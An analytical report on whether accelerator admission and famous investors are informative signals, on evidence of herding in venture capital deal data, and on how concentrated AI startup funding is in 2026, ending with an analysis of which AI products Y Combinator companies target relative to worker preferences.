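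Hegde also has a stake in the results. He founded and directs Endless Frontier Labs, an accelerator at NYU Stern, and the school's summary names it first among the best performers, before YC and Techstars. *In NYU Stern's Endless Frontier Labs, MBAs Help Bring Science & Tech Startups To Market* (Poets&Quants for Execs) reports that 83% of its startups had raised at least one round, compared with 77% at YC and 73% at Techstars. Those rates aren't adjusted for differences in the startups each accelerator admitted. The finding that most programmes do harm doesn't depend on where one accelerator ranks, but Endless Frontier Labs' place near the top needs confirmation from researchers with no stake in it.

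Other accelerators also have a stake in the findings. Techstars quotes the 60% to 80% figure in *Why 60% to 80% of Accelerators Fail Founders* (2026), which counts Techstars among the exceptions and ends by inviting founders to apply.

### How much weight one name deserves

Admission to a top accelerator deserves considerable weight when an investor knows almost nothing else about a startup. In the invented example, an admitted startup is ten times as likely as a rejected one to become a healthy business, and the Start-Up Chile results suggest that skilled selectors find better companies. Admission deserves less weight once the investor has looked at the founders and the early results, because the accelerator judged the same things. At Hallen's accelerators, finalists whose founders had raised venture capital before had a 69% chance of getting in, compared with 14% for the rest.

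Every company at Demo Day has the same accelerator behind it, so the accelerator's name can't help an investor choose between them. Unless investors back the whole batch, they have to judge individual companies themselves instead of relying only on the accelerator.

Admission is also weak evidence that a startup has been through due diligence. The accelerators Hallen and colleagues studied interviewed founders for 10 to 30 minutes and checked startups much less thoroughly before admission than angels or venture funds do. A short interview is enough to form a view of two founders, but not to verify that a customer's contract is real or that the software works as claimed.

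A low acceptance rate isn't proof of good selection either. The fall in YC's rate reflects the number of applicants more than how well YC chooses. Gustafsson's *Sharpening the selection of innovation projects can bring unexpected setbacks* describes a study in which Sharapov and Dahlander followed 3,580 applications to an accelerator that kept tightening its process. The strictest version led to more wrong decisions. Assessors relied too much on founders' past successes, which were partly luck. Newcomers with good ideas also stopped applying, and experienced teams sent in side projects.

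Whether an admitted startup is a good investment also depends on its price. Suppose a healthy business in the invented example is worth $200 million after five years, ignoring dilution from later investors. At a $40 million valuation, $100,000 buys 0.25% of an admitted startup. That stake would be worth $500,000 if the company succeeded, so with a 20% chance of success it is worth $100,000 on average, and the investor breaks even. The same $100,000 invested in a narrowly rejected startup at a $20 million valuation would be worth $150,000 on average. Invested in a randomly chosen rejected startup, it would be worth only $80,000 on average, even at a $5 million valuation.

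In this example, admission justifies a price about a third higher than a near miss would get, because 20% is a third more than 15%. If investors pay twice as much, more of the premium comes from the attention that the accelerator's name attracts than from the information that admission provides. They can't easily invest in the near misses instead, because accelerators announce only the startups they admit. About 15% of the startups that Hallen's accelerators turned down at the final stage later joined another accelerator, and others presumably raised money without one.

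These studies follow the startups' results, not the returns of investors who paid Demo Day prices, so they don't measure the real premium. Most of the startups also date from before 2020, when a good team took much longer to build a prototype and YC's standard deal was far smaller.

The name of a less famous accelerator deserves little weight until the investor has seen how its earlier graduates did. NYU Stern gives investors similar advice. Chan, Patel and Phan studied 1,442 startups from 117 programmes in 22 countries and attributed only 11% to 14% of the differences in their venture funding to the accelerator they attended. An investor has to look at the company itself for most of what separates it from other startups.

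## What investment records show about investors following one another

Databases of venture deals list who invested in which company, when and usually how much, but not why. Economists who look for herding in them start with the narrower question of whether investors cluster more than they would by chance.

### Measuring a crowd

The usual method of measuring herding comes from a 1992 study of stock market funds by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny. Suppose that in a typical industry, half of the active funds increase their investment in a given quarter. In freight software, 8 out of 10 do, which is 30 percentage points above normal. But ten funds that decided by tossing coins would miss an even split by 12 points on average, so the herding score is 30 − 12 = 18 points. If 80 out of 100 funds had increased their investment, chance would account for only 4 points and the score would be 26.

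The score measures clustering, so a technology shock would raise it just as herding would.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Herd Behavior in Venture Capital Market*, adapted the method to China, where funds had rushed to invest in bike-sharing companies, many of which later went bankrupt. Using 24,204 investments made between 2001 and 2017, they compared how fast the number of deals grew in each industry with the average growth across all industries, rather than counting funds. The average herding score was 0.205, and they concluded that Chinese venture funds herd.

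That conclusion depends heavily on how Zhang and colleagues built the score. The usual method subtracts the average gap that chance would produce. They subtracted a much lower figure, 1.96 standard deviations below the average gap in their data. The lowest of their 416 scores was 0.169, so the figure they subtracted was almost certainly negative, in which case even an industry growing at exactly the average rate would count as a herd.

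The comparisons between industries are more useful, because changing the scale's starting point doesn't affect them. Scores were higher in industries with little past investment, where funds had less information and more reason to copy. They were also higher where listed companies had high stock market valuations, which every fund could see. The researchers concluded that some funds were copying and others were responding to the same public information.

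Arithmetic could explain part of the first result. Five new deals make an industry with 20 past deals grow by 25%, while an industry with 2,000 past deals would need 500 new ones to grow as much. Small industries therefore swing further from the average even if investors don't copy one another. But the link between scarce information and clustering was weaker in industries covered by more stock analysts, which fits copying better than arithmetic.

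Clustering was also associated with worse results. Of the 1,665 exits in the data (occasions when a fund ended its investment), 59% were stock market listings or acquisitions, the outcomes that usually make money. By the study's estimates, raising the herding score by 0.05, a typical difference between industries, would cut that to about 50%. Copied investments may be worse, but a crowded industry also has more companies competing for the same customers, which would hurt them even if every fund had chosen independently.

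In *The Fast and The Curious*, Bubna, Das and Hanouna (2013) studied what happens when venture firms move into new fields, using data on 9,895 firms worldwide between 1980 and 2010. They sorted investments into 20 styles, such as computer companies in California and Massachusetts. They then scored how much each firm's mix changed from year to year, with 0 meaning the same mix and 1 meaning no overlap. A firm that had invested only in medical companies and then put an equal amount into computing would score 0.29.

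The firms that drifted most took an average of 1,251 days to exit an investment, compared with 1,156 for those that drifted least. Drifting was still associated with slower and rarer exits after Bubna and colleagues controlled for differences in age, experience and style. The link was clear among firms at least 11 years old, which had expertise to lose, but not among younger ones. It was also clear among "herders", whose investments resembled the average firm's, but not among "contrarians". Past drift predicted later performance, while past performance didn't predict later drift, which suggests that poor results weren't what pushed firms into new fields.

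A firm that changes fields with the crowd seems to do worse than one that stays put, but the evidence that following the crowd is the cause is weaker. Bubna and colleagues counted any firm as a herder if its mix had even a slight positive correlation with the average over five years, so a computer specialist would count during a computer boom even if it ignored what other firms did. The lack of a clear effect among contrarians may only mean that there were too few of them to detect one.

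### The dot-com boom as a cascade

Investors can also follow one another into a belief about strategy. In the late 1990s many of them thought that an internet company had to "get big fast", spending heavily to win customers before competitors arrived. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) modeled this belief as an information cascade in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*

In their model, venture funds meet opportunities one at a time. Each opportunity suits a large launch, a small launch or none at all, and the fund has an imperfect private signal about which. Funds see the size of one another's investments immediately but learn only later whether those investments made money. In the paper's example, funds lean towards large launches from the start. After five large investments in a row, the sixth fund makes a large one regardless of its own signal.

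A single failed launch can break the cascade, as in the 1992 theory. The model adds an explanation for why the market crashed instead of correcting itself. The funds' own investors can't tell large launches from small ones, and they learn the results later than the funds do. They also know that fund managers may take too many risks because they share in profits but not in losses. After enough failures, these investors stop investing altogether, even though the funds have by then switched to smaller launches that are more likely to work.

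The history of the internet boom broadly matches this account. After the 1998 Christmas season, reporters judged online shops by their sales, and they began asking about profits only after the 1999 season. The average venture investment in internet companies nearly quadrupled between early 1996 and the summer of 2000, then fell back to its old level by mid-2002. New commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001.

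Goldfarb and colleagues also followed 788 internet companies that had sent business plans to one venture fund. About 48% were still operating in 2004, and they closed at about the same rate as early makers of cars and televisions, or more slowly. Companies that had raised venture capital were no more likely to survive than the others. The researchers suggest that the boom produced too few internet companies. If founders also believed that the first big company would win the market, many would not have tried to compete. A founder with Cormorant's idea might likewise give up after hearing that a rival had raised $100 million, even if freight claims could support a dozen small companies.

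The model shows only that a cascade could have caused the boom. It can produce many different histories, and Goldfarb and colleagues concentrated on those that resemble the real one. Nobody recorded the funds' private signals, so researchers cannot check whether funds ignored them. The stock market could instead explain the boom, because while the public was eager to buy shares in almost any internet company, a fund could expect to profit even if it privately doubted the strategy.

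### What a fund's record says about its judgment

Following a successful fund makes sense if its success comes from good judgment. In venture capital, past success predicts future success. Kaplan and Schoar found in 2005 that the correlation between the returns of a firm's successive venture funds approached 0.7. Among funds that trade public shares, the correlation is close to zero.

*The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) analyzed 46,013 investments made between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE Business School (2019), where Samila works. About 20% of the investments ended in a stock market listing. Each extra listing among a venture capital firm's first ten investments raised the listing rate of its later investments by about 1.6 percentage points, or 8%. The advantage faded with time and had more or less disappeared after the 60th company.

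Early winners' advantage shrank by about half when the researchers compared investments made in the same year, state, industry and stage, so about half of it came from where and when they invested. The success of other firms that had invested in the same places at the same times predicted a firm's later results about as well as its own early success did. Early winners had succeeded mostly because they invested where and when other firms also did well. When they entered new industries or regions, they chose no better than anyone else.

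The firms' early success did change what they could invest in. They joined larger groups of investors, became better connected, and moved into later rounds, where it is easier to tell which companies are doing well. These changes accounted for 57% to 74% of the advantage that remained after allowing for place and time. Nanda and colleagues conclude that founders and other investors take early success as a sign of ability and offer the firm better deals, which keep its record strong. Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, has estimated that success is about 10% picking companies and 90% finding the right deals and being chosen by their founders.

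An angel who follows a well-known fund into Cormorant may still do well, because such funds get into good companies. But that access makes the fund's name weaker evidence of its judgment. The name may also help less in a downturn. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Shi and co-authors in which well-connected firms outperformed others in booms but not in busts.

Skill may still explain part of the pattern. In 2015 Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf found large, lasting differences in performance between individual partners at the same firm. But partners take their contacts with them when they move, so these differences could also reflect access. In 2017 Korteweg and Sørensen found that skill contributed to returns, but returns were so noisy that it was hard to tell which managers were skilled. Nanda and colleagues counted only successful exits, so they would have missed any skill at putting more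 money into the best companies and abandoning the rest.

### Comparing investors with random draws

*Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) uses Crunchbase, a database of publicly announced funding rounds, to study startups founded between 2010 and 2022. The data cover 8,249 investors and 26,522 startups, although a startup that raised money at several stages may count more than once.

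Each investment's score was the amount the startup raised in its next round divided by the amount it raised in the current one. Cormorant, which raised $4 million and then $15 million, would score 3.75. An investment scored zero if the startup raised nothing more within three years. An investor's score was the average across its portfolio.

They then built random portfolios to compare with the real ones. They replaced each of an investor's deals with one drawn at random from the same year, industry group and region, and repeated this 1,000 times for every investor. The random portfolios kept the size, timing and focus of the real ones, but not the choice of companies.

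Real and random portfolios had very similar scores. Real portfolios were no more likely than random ones to score above 5. About 18% of portfolios scored zero because none of their startups raised another round, and this share was about two points lower for real portfolios than for random ones.

Some investors did extremely well, but so do some random portfolios. If 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets ten heads. Knicker and colleagues therefore compared the best investor with the expected best of the same number of random portfolios, the second-best with the expected second-best, and so on. Even the top investors did no better than expected by chance for their rank, and most of those near the top did slightly worse.

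This is strong evidence against treating a spectacular portfolio as proof of skill, but weaker evidence that no investor has skill. Suppose each startup has a 10% chance of becoming a big winner, and one investor in ten is skilled enough to raise that to 12%. Among portfolios of five startups, the share with at least one winner would rise only from 41.0% to 41.6%. A comparison of thousands of portfolios could easily miss that difference. Knicker and colleagues say their results don't show that individual managers lack skill.

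The random portfolios also contain only companies that some investor had already backed, so the comparison can't show whether venture investors as a group choose better than people outside the industry would. It doesn't measure skill at choosing the right industry or year either, because the random portfolios match the real ones on both.

The more serious problem for the study of herding is the definition of success. A larger next round, like the seed rounds that follow an accelerator, may show only that investors followed a famous name. In a fashionable industry, every company's next round may be inflated, and comparison with random portfolios from the same industry and year hides this inflation.

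Investors may follow famous names even if the startups that famous funds back do no better than the random draws, because a famous name can raise the amounts of both rounds. Suppose Cormorant would have raised $2 million and then $7.5 million without a famous backer, and that a famous backer doubles both amounts. Its score, the second amount divided by the first, is 3.75 either way. The similarity between real and random portfolios is therefore compatible with a great deal of herding or with none.

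### Mistakes that investors share

Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, found that a computer model could predict which investments would turn out badly, which would be impossible if choosing startups were pure chance. They used survey and tax records for 121,936 French companies founded in 1998, 2002, 2006 and 2010. Unlike deal databases, these records include companies that never raised venture capital. They trained the model on the first three groups, using facts an investor could have known when each company started, and tested it on the 2010 group.

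Investors' choices often matched the model's predictions. The typical venture-backed company had a higher predicted chance of a successful exit than 83% of all new companies. But investors also backed companies that the model correctly predicted would do badly, and missed others that it correctly predicted would do well. Lyonnet and Stern estimated that dropping the half of the portfolio with the worst predictions would have raised the average return by 40%. They estimated a 50% increase from choosing the companies with the best predictions, using only industries and places where venture funds already invested.

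Many of the errors involved the founders' backgrounds. Given each trait's effect on predicted success, graduates of elite schools were three times as likely to get funding as was justified, founders based in Paris twice as likely, and men 1.4 times as likely. These founders succeeded more often on average, but investors overestimated the difference. Lyonnet and Stern attribute this to stereotyping. When investors picture a great success, they picture someone from an elite school and give that feature too much weight.

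These results fit with those of Knicker and colleagues better than they first appear to. If every fund favors the same schools and city, they all overlook the same good companies. Swapping one fund's investments for another's then changes little, and no fund stands out from a random draw, even though all of them could do better. This can happen without the funds watching one another, because they all rely on the same universities' admissions decisions.

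The size of the possible gains is less certain. Lyonnet and Stern had to estimate most returns, because companies without investors have no investment return. The records also don't show which companies wanted venture capital. Many good businesses don't, so investors didn't necessarily overlook them. Lyonnet and Stern therefore repeated the analysis with companies that said they were short of money, planned to hire or had a new idea. The gap narrowed but remained large. In a response to the paper, *Discussion of "Machine Learning about Venture Capital Choices"*, Nanda (2025) still recommended tighter comparison groups and more attention to other possible reasons for the emphasis on certain founders.

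Some American evidence supports this. Institutional Investor's *Venture Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments* describes a study by Davenport of startups that went through one of the top 100 accelerators and incubators between 2009 and 2016. An algorithm could identify many of the bad investments among these startups too, so an accelerator's approval had not removed the predictable mistakes.

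### What deal records leave out

Deal records contain only completed deals. If thirty funds turned Cormorant down before one invested, the database shows one investor and no refusals. It also doesn't show who had the chance to invest, which Nanda and colleagues identify as the main difficulty in studying access to deals. A fund that never backed Cormorant may have rejected it, lost it to a rival or never heard of it.

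The order in which funds invest is weak evidence that they are copying one another. A fund that enters a field two years after its rivals may be copying them, or it may have been waiting for proof that the technology works. Mahdikhani (2025) offers a third explanation in *Why Venture Later?*. Checking whether a new kind of company is viable takes managers time and money, and limited partners can't see or directly reward that work. Managers therefore do too little of it and enter new industries late, even if they pay no attention to one another.

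Deal records also make it hard to tell co-investment from herding. They typically list everyone in a round together, so an angel who spent a month examining Cormorant looks the same as one who signed because of the lead investor.

A venture firm's own files on the companies it considered can fill some of these gaps. Lyonnet and Stern cite a 2023 study in which Jang and Kaplan examined the deals that one early-stage American firm saw. The firm was good at identifying strong startups, though it gave the founding team too much weight. Such files are better evidence of skill than a list of successful investments because they include the companies the firm turned down.

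## How concentrated AI funding is in 2026

Deal records at least show which companies investors chose. Funding totals reveal less about any one decision, but they measure how much money has gone into one industry and a few companies, and a claim that investors herd into AI has to be consistent with them. The data companies Crunchbase and CB Insights compile totals for startup deals worldwide, and the accounting firm KPMG publishes a quarterly global report. PitchBook, another data company, covers the United States with the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body.

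### Four counts of the same boom

*Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) reports Crunchbase's figures, and *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026) reports them for the third quarter. *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports CB Insights' figures. The US figures for the first half come from PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), and the later ones from NVCA (2026). Two KPMG reports give global figures, one for the first half (KPMG, 2026) and one for the third quarter (KPMG, 2026).

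| Compiler | Area | January to June | July to September | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase | World | $510 billion | $159 billion | 64% (July to September) |
| CB Insights | World | $511 billion | $187 billion | 71% (January to September) |
| KPMG | World | $560 billion | $171 billion | no figure |
| PitchBook and NVCA | US | $413 billion | $98 billion | 83% (January to September) |

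The US total for the first nine months was $515.8 billion, already 44% above the previous full-year record, set in 2021. KPMG's two figures add up to $731 billion worldwide, about $20 billion below the 2021 record in KPMG's data, with three months left in the year.

Crunchbase and CB Insights reported similar totals for AI funding in the third quarter, $102 billion and $103 billion, but differed much more on funding for other companies. Crunchbase counted $57 billion and CB Insights $84 billion, so AI's share of all funding was 64% by Crunchbase's count and 55% by CB Insights' count. CB Insights included $2.2 billion for Liverpool FC, a football club. That is a small part of the gap, but it suggests that CB Insights defines startups broadly.

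According to PitchBook-NVCA, investors had committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round before the company announced it, so the headline figure overstated the amount of new money.

Deal counts are less reliable than dollar totals because small deals often come to light late. CB Insights counted almost 23,500 deals worldwide through September, 18.1% fewer than a year before, and 6,900 in the third quarter, down 23.2%. In April, CB Insights' *Venture Report Q1 2026* (2026) put the first quarter at 6,598 deals, the lowest since late 2016. The figures Kommersant reported in October imply about 8,600 deals for the first quarter, 30% more, while the quarter's dollar total had grown by only about 2%. If the third-quarter count also grows by 30%, it will reach about 9,000, CB Insights' figure for the third quarter of 2025. The whole decline could therefore be a reporting delay rather than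 a sign that money is going to fewer companies, unless CB Insights changed what it counts in the meantime.

PitchBook tries to account for deals that haven't surfaced yet by adding an estimate of them. It estimates about 14,700 US deals in nine months, compared with 16,300 in all of 2025, so the pace is about 20% faster.

### AI's share without the giants

AI companies took $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion invested in US startups in the first half of 2026, or 86%, but made up only 43.2% of the deals. In 2025 they took 65.5% of the money and made up 43.3% of the deals. The 2026 jump in AI's share of the money came from larger deals, since its share of deals barely changed. That share had grown earlier, from about 15% in 2016 to roughly a third in 2023.

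The AI label is broad. PitchBook's list of top private companies tags Stripe, which processes payments, and Notion, which makes note-taking software, as AI and machine learning. A company can move into the category by adding AI features, without any investor changing their mind.

A few large rounds also distort AI's share of the money. The calculations below subtract the largest rounds from the PitchBook-NVCA totals for the first half. The round sizes come from KPMG (2026) for the first quarter and from PitchBook-NVCA and KPMG for the second. PitchBook appears to count all six companies as AI.

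| Rounds left out | AI funding | All funding | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $355.9 billion | $412.7 billion | 86% |
| OpenAI ($122 billion) | $233.9 billion | $290.7 billion | 80% |
| Also Anthropic ($30.6 billion and $65 billion) | $138.3 billion | $195.1 billion | 71% |
| Also xAI ($20 billion), Waymo ($16 billion), Prometheus ($12 billion) and Databricks ($7 billion) | $83.3 billion | $140.1 billion | 59% |

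Seven rounds, out of an estimated 9,646, took two-thirds of all the money. AI got 59% of the rest, well above its share of deals, so the tilt towards AI is smaller without those rounds but still there. CB Insights' worldwide figures are similar. Through September OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, and excluding them lowers AI's share from 71% to ($495.5 billion − $227 billion) / ($698.3 billion − $227 billion) = 57%.

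### Large rounds, small rounds

Investors can favor a sector and still spread their money across many companies. In 2026, venture money is concentrated both in AI and in a few companies, though the concentration in a few companies has eased during the year. By KPMG's figures, ten rounds took 62% of the world's venture money in the first quarter, and the ten largest took 46% in the second. By Crunchbase's figures, rounds of $1 billion or more took about a third in the third quarter. There were 27 of these rounds, compared with 14 in the first quarter and 16 in the second.

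According to CB Insights, the average deal grew from $23 million in 2025 to $49.8 million through September 2026, while the median rose only from $3 million to $3.4 million.

Seed and early-stage startups get a shrinking share of the total. In the US, rounds under $100 million, which include nearly all seed rounds and most Series A rounds, took 43.8% of the money in 2024, 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026. Their share fell mostly because giant rounds brought in additional money. Rounds under $100 million drew $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026, so they are on course for about the same amount this year as last year.

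More startups are also raising money for the first time. PitchBook-NVCA estimates 5,674 first financings in six months, which puts this year on pace for a record of more than 10,000.

Funding gets tighter at Series A, the round after seed. *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) summarizes an analysis by the investment firm DataTribe of PitchBook data on US rounds from seed to Series E. Seed deals are at their highest level in about three years, while the number of Series A rounds has been roughly flat since early 2025. The median company raising a Series A is now worth almost 4.6 times as much as the median seed company, up from under 3 times at the end of 2024. DataTribe thinks a strong Series A candidate now needs about $3 million in annual recurring revenue, compared with a rule of thumb of $1 million a few years ago.

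When more seed companies compete for the same number of Series A rounds, a backer who can help secure one becomes more valuable, so angels have more reason to follow the famous funds.

### Who holds the money

In 2026 limited partners have favored a small group of venture firms. US venture funds raised $108.5 billion through September, and 78.1% of that went to funds of $500 million or more, which were only 6% of the funds that closed. First-time funds raised about 4.5%, and just 81 of them closed, which puts the year on pace for the lowest count in a decade. Fundraising was even more concentrated in the first quarter, when five firms raised 73.1% of all new money, the next ten raised 15.4% and everyone else raised 11.5%, according to the first-quarter edition of PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026).

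Limited partners have a reason to back venture firms with strong past returns, since those returns predict later ones. But each time a new firm fails to raise a fund, one fewer investor is judging startups independently. Rick Zullo of Equal Ventures, a small early-stage firm, says in the *Venture Monitor* that firms with "heat" close their funds very quickly, while others struggle even with solid returns on paper.

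In October 2026 Strebulaev and Jackson published a ranking of the venture firms behind US AI companies. EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz Leads AI Venture Ranking* (2026) reports that ten firms hold 60% of the points that the top 100 received. Andreessen Horowitz is first with 22,509 points, followed by Lightspeed (14,422), Menlo Ventures (13,464) and Sequoia (10,855). The top three hold 29%, which implies about 174,000 points in total. The top ten therefore average around 10,000 points each, compared with fewer than 800 for the other ninety.

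A point is a unit in a model of how much value a firm's investments have produced. The model includes a company's valuation, how much later rounds have diluted the firm's stake, the net profit, the value the investor added and how to split credit between the firm and the individual who made the deal. It also includes a term for "human-capital decay", which presumably gives older deals less weight. Points don't measure cash invested or returns paid out. A firm that put a few million dollars into Anthropic early on could easily score higher than one that put hundreds of millions into less successful companies.

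The 60% is weak evidence about herding, and it doesn't mean that ten firms supply 60% of the money. If a hundred firms chose startups by lottery, and ten of them happened to draw a company that ended up with 60% of all the value, those ten would hold at least 60% of the points even though no firm had followed another. Strebulaev and Jackson attribute the concentration to a small number of AI companies and the weight of recent investments, with deals made since 2023 accounting for 80% of the points. They also warn that much of the value exists only on paper.

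Seed investing is also concentrated when measured by the number of investments, but among different investors. Y Combinator made at least 221 seed investments in the third quarter, according to Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, and Antler, the next most active investor, made 31. Few of the firms in the ranking could make first investments in as many companies as Y Combinator.

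### Computing power, revenue and suppliers

Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, also writing in the *Venture Monitor*, attributes the concentration in AI to the sector's large capital needs and to an industry consensus about how far the technology will reach. The consensus may come from herding, but the need for capital is a separate cause.

Training a large model requires spending on chips, buildings and electricity long before customers pay anything, so a single well-informed investor with unlimited funds would also give a laboratory a thousand times more than it gave Cormorant. Chambless compares the biggest investments to private infrastructure finance. The third-quarter figures fit that comparison, since Crunchbase found that the data center, semiconductor, energy, robotics and aerospace sectors each raised $10 billion or more.

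High costs explain why a company raises a lot of money but not why investors value it highly, because a company that burns more cash is worth less, other things being equal. The median AI company raising a Series A in the first half was valued at $83 million before the new money, compared with $44 million for the median company outside AI. Most of those AI companies rent their models and have no data centers to build.

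PitchBook-NVCA attributes today's high valuations mainly to the expectation that AI companies will grow fast and capture markets, whereas it says low interest rates lifted valuations in 2021. Some data support this explanation. Of the AI companies that first raised venture money in 2025, 12.1% had raised a second round by June 2026, compared with 6.9% of other companies. When AI companies raise again, the median valuation is 2.2 times the previous one, compared with 1.6 times for other companies. But both measures depend on investors' willingness to pay, so they would also rise if investors were only copying one another. The published data don't include the revenue figures that would settle the question.

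The biggest rounds include many corporate investors that also sell to the companies they fund. Corporate investors took part in only 21.1% of US deals in the first half, the lowest share in a decade, but those deals accounted for 82.6% of the money invested. The 82.6% includes money from other investors, because PitchBook counts the whole round even if only one corporate investor joins. A $1 billion cheque from the only corporate investor in a $100 billion round adds $100 billion to the total.

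Companies that supply AI companies also invest large sums in them. Huxiu reports that Google contributed $10 billion to Anthropic's $65 billion round and Amazon contributed $5 billion. Both also rent computing power to Anthropic. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, put more than $40 billion into AI companies in the first four months of 2026.

A supplier can afford to pay more than an outside investor for the same shares. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends $8 billion of it on the chipmaker's products, which it would not have bought otherwise. If the chipmaker keeps 60% of that $8 billion as profit, it gets $4.8 billion back, so it breaks even if the shares are worth only $5.2 billion. An outside investor would be wrong to take the chipmaker's investment as a sign that $10 billion was a fair price, even though the chipmaker's own decision was sound.

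Suppliers and customers may also know more than ordinary funds do. Jane Street, a trading firm, invested in the chip startup Etched in July, was testing its chips and installing the first racks by August, and then led the next round. Testing the product gives an investor about as good a private signal as it can get. Other investors can learn much more from following a customer who has tried the product than from following a supplier who needs the order.

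### A billion dollars before a product

Revenue can't explain the rounds raised by the new model laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and within months it had raised $1 billion in its first round. KPMG listed that round among the largest of the quarter in *Global VC investment drops from $95.5 billion to $70.1 billion quarter-over-quarter* (2024), a release carried by Media OutReach Newswire. The company had no product and said it would not release one until it had built a safe superintelligence. In the third quarter of 2026 it raised another $5 billion. Advanced Machine Intelligence, which Yann LeCun started after leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, also raised $1 billion in its first round, in the first quarter of 2026, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026). That was about 300 times the size of the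 median deal.

Investors in such a company have almost nothing to examine except the founders. What they know about the founders is public, and much of it reflects other employers' judgments, so these rounds are perhaps the purest case of reliance on gatekeeper signals in the market. They needn't involve herding, since each fund can read the same biographies and decide to invest on its own.

The expected return can also justify the bet. Suppose investors pay $1 billion for a fifth of a new laboratory and later rounds halve their stake. If the laboratory one day matches OpenAI's last valuation of $852 billion, their tenth will be worth about $85 billion, so they break even if the chance of that is about 1 in 85. Those odds don't seem absurd for a laboratory led by one of the field's best-known researchers. But private investors also set the $852 billion valuation. If herding has inflated it,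 the case for investing in every new laboratory looks stronger than it should, even to a fund that does its own calculations and ignores what other investors do.

Companies founded since 2022 raised half of all startup funding in the third quarter, and five of the eight startups that raised $3 billion or more were at most four years old.

### What herding would look like in the totals

AI's share of US deals was flat between 2025 and the first half of 2026, and worldwide the number of AI deals fell slightly faster than the number of deals overall. If investors were following one another into AI in growing numbers, AI's share should have risen. They may have crowded into AI between 2023 and 2025, but AI models also improved enormously in those years, which gave investors a good reason to fund AI startups.

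A record number of startups are getting their first investment. If investors were herding into particular companies, that number should be lower. The startups could still be copies of a few fashionable ideas, which a count of companies doesn't measure.

Later rounds look more like herding. Crossover investors, which buy shares in both private and listed companies, took part in rounds worth $325.1 billion in the first half of 2026, more than double the figure for all of 2025, yet they joined fewer deals than at any time since 2019. PitchBook-NVCA describes a shrinking group of these investors putting larger sums into the same few companies. They can see who else is investing, and many answer to clients who would ask why they had missed Anthropic. But the concentration may also have other causes, since late-stage investors can study years of accounts and only a few companies can absorb such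 large investments.

Prices also fit the pattern. PitchBook-NVCA says that the largest AI valuations set the comparisons for companies at every stage, and that a high valuation can intensify competition to invest in the most sought-after companies. Prices that rise with demand normally hold back a cascade, but not if investors treat one company's high price as evidence about the next. Anthropic's pre-money valuation rose from $350 billion to $900 billion in three months. If that lets Cormorant's founders ask for a higher price, the seed investors who agree to it are responding to a judgment about a different business.

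PitchBook-NVCA does not test this claim. A good test would compare AI startups with other startups that have the same revenue, growth and costs, to see whether the AI companies still sell at higher prices and whether the difference appears before or after a well-known fund invests. A difference that existed beforehand would suggest that investors independently expect more from AI, while one that appeared only afterwards would suggest that they were following the fund.

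## Which AI products get funded

A record number of startups are raising money for the first time, but many may be building much the same thing. If accelerators and well-known funds prefer certain products and other investors follow them, a few people's tastes could determine which AI tools exist. Y Combinator (YC) is the easiest gatekeeper to study because it publishes a directory describing the companies it has backed. Three groups of researchers have used language models to match those descriptions to O*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks.

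### What workers want automated

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. Workers thought about their job security and how much they enjoyed a task, then rated how much they wanted AI to do all of it for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well existing AI could do each task. The two ratings sort the tasks into four zones:

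| Zone | Do workers want AI to do it? | Could AI do it in early 2025? | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | Yes | Yes | 43.1% |
| Red light | No | Yes | 31.6% |
| R&D opportunity | Yes | Not yet | 12.7% |
| Low priority | No | Not yet | 12.6% |

If AI can handle claims clerks' freight paperwork, Cormorant's product is in the green light zone if the clerks want to hand that work over and in the red light zone if they would rather keep it.

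The researchers then had a language model read the descriptions of 1,723 AI companies in YC's directory and match each company to the tasks it served, which could be several. Of these matches, 41.0% fell in the red light and low priority zones, where workers didn't want automation. Shao and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between investment and what workers want.

But those two zones contain 44.2% of the 844 tasks, so they would have received the same share of matches if companies had ignored what workers wanted and spread themselves evenly over the tasks. The average unwanted task had about 12% fewer matches than the average wanted one, and the number of companies per task didn't differ significantly between zones. YC's companies therefore don't favor unwanted tasks, but they don't seem to aim at the wanted ones either.

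Even that is uncertain, because the sorting of tasks into zones is noisy. Workers who did the same task often disagreed, and only about 5% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between tasks. The survey's 7,016 ratings allow at most about eight per task, and with eight, roughly 70% of the spread in the averages would depend on which workers happened to answer. Many tasks are probably in the wrong zone, which could hide a real tendency to build what workers want. Shao and colleagues repeated the sorting with 238 tasks on which workers agreed more, and each zone's share of tasks stayed almost the same, but this check did not cover how companies are distributed across the zones.

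"Unwanted" is also a strong word for most of these tasks. Only 6% of all tasks had an average rating of 2 (slightly) or lower, so workers were usually lukewarm rather than opposed. The matching also didn't measure automation, because the researchers asked the model whether people who do a task are among a product's intended users. A tool that helps editors work faster therefore counts the same as one that replaces them. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and they might welcome a product of that kind even in the red light zone.

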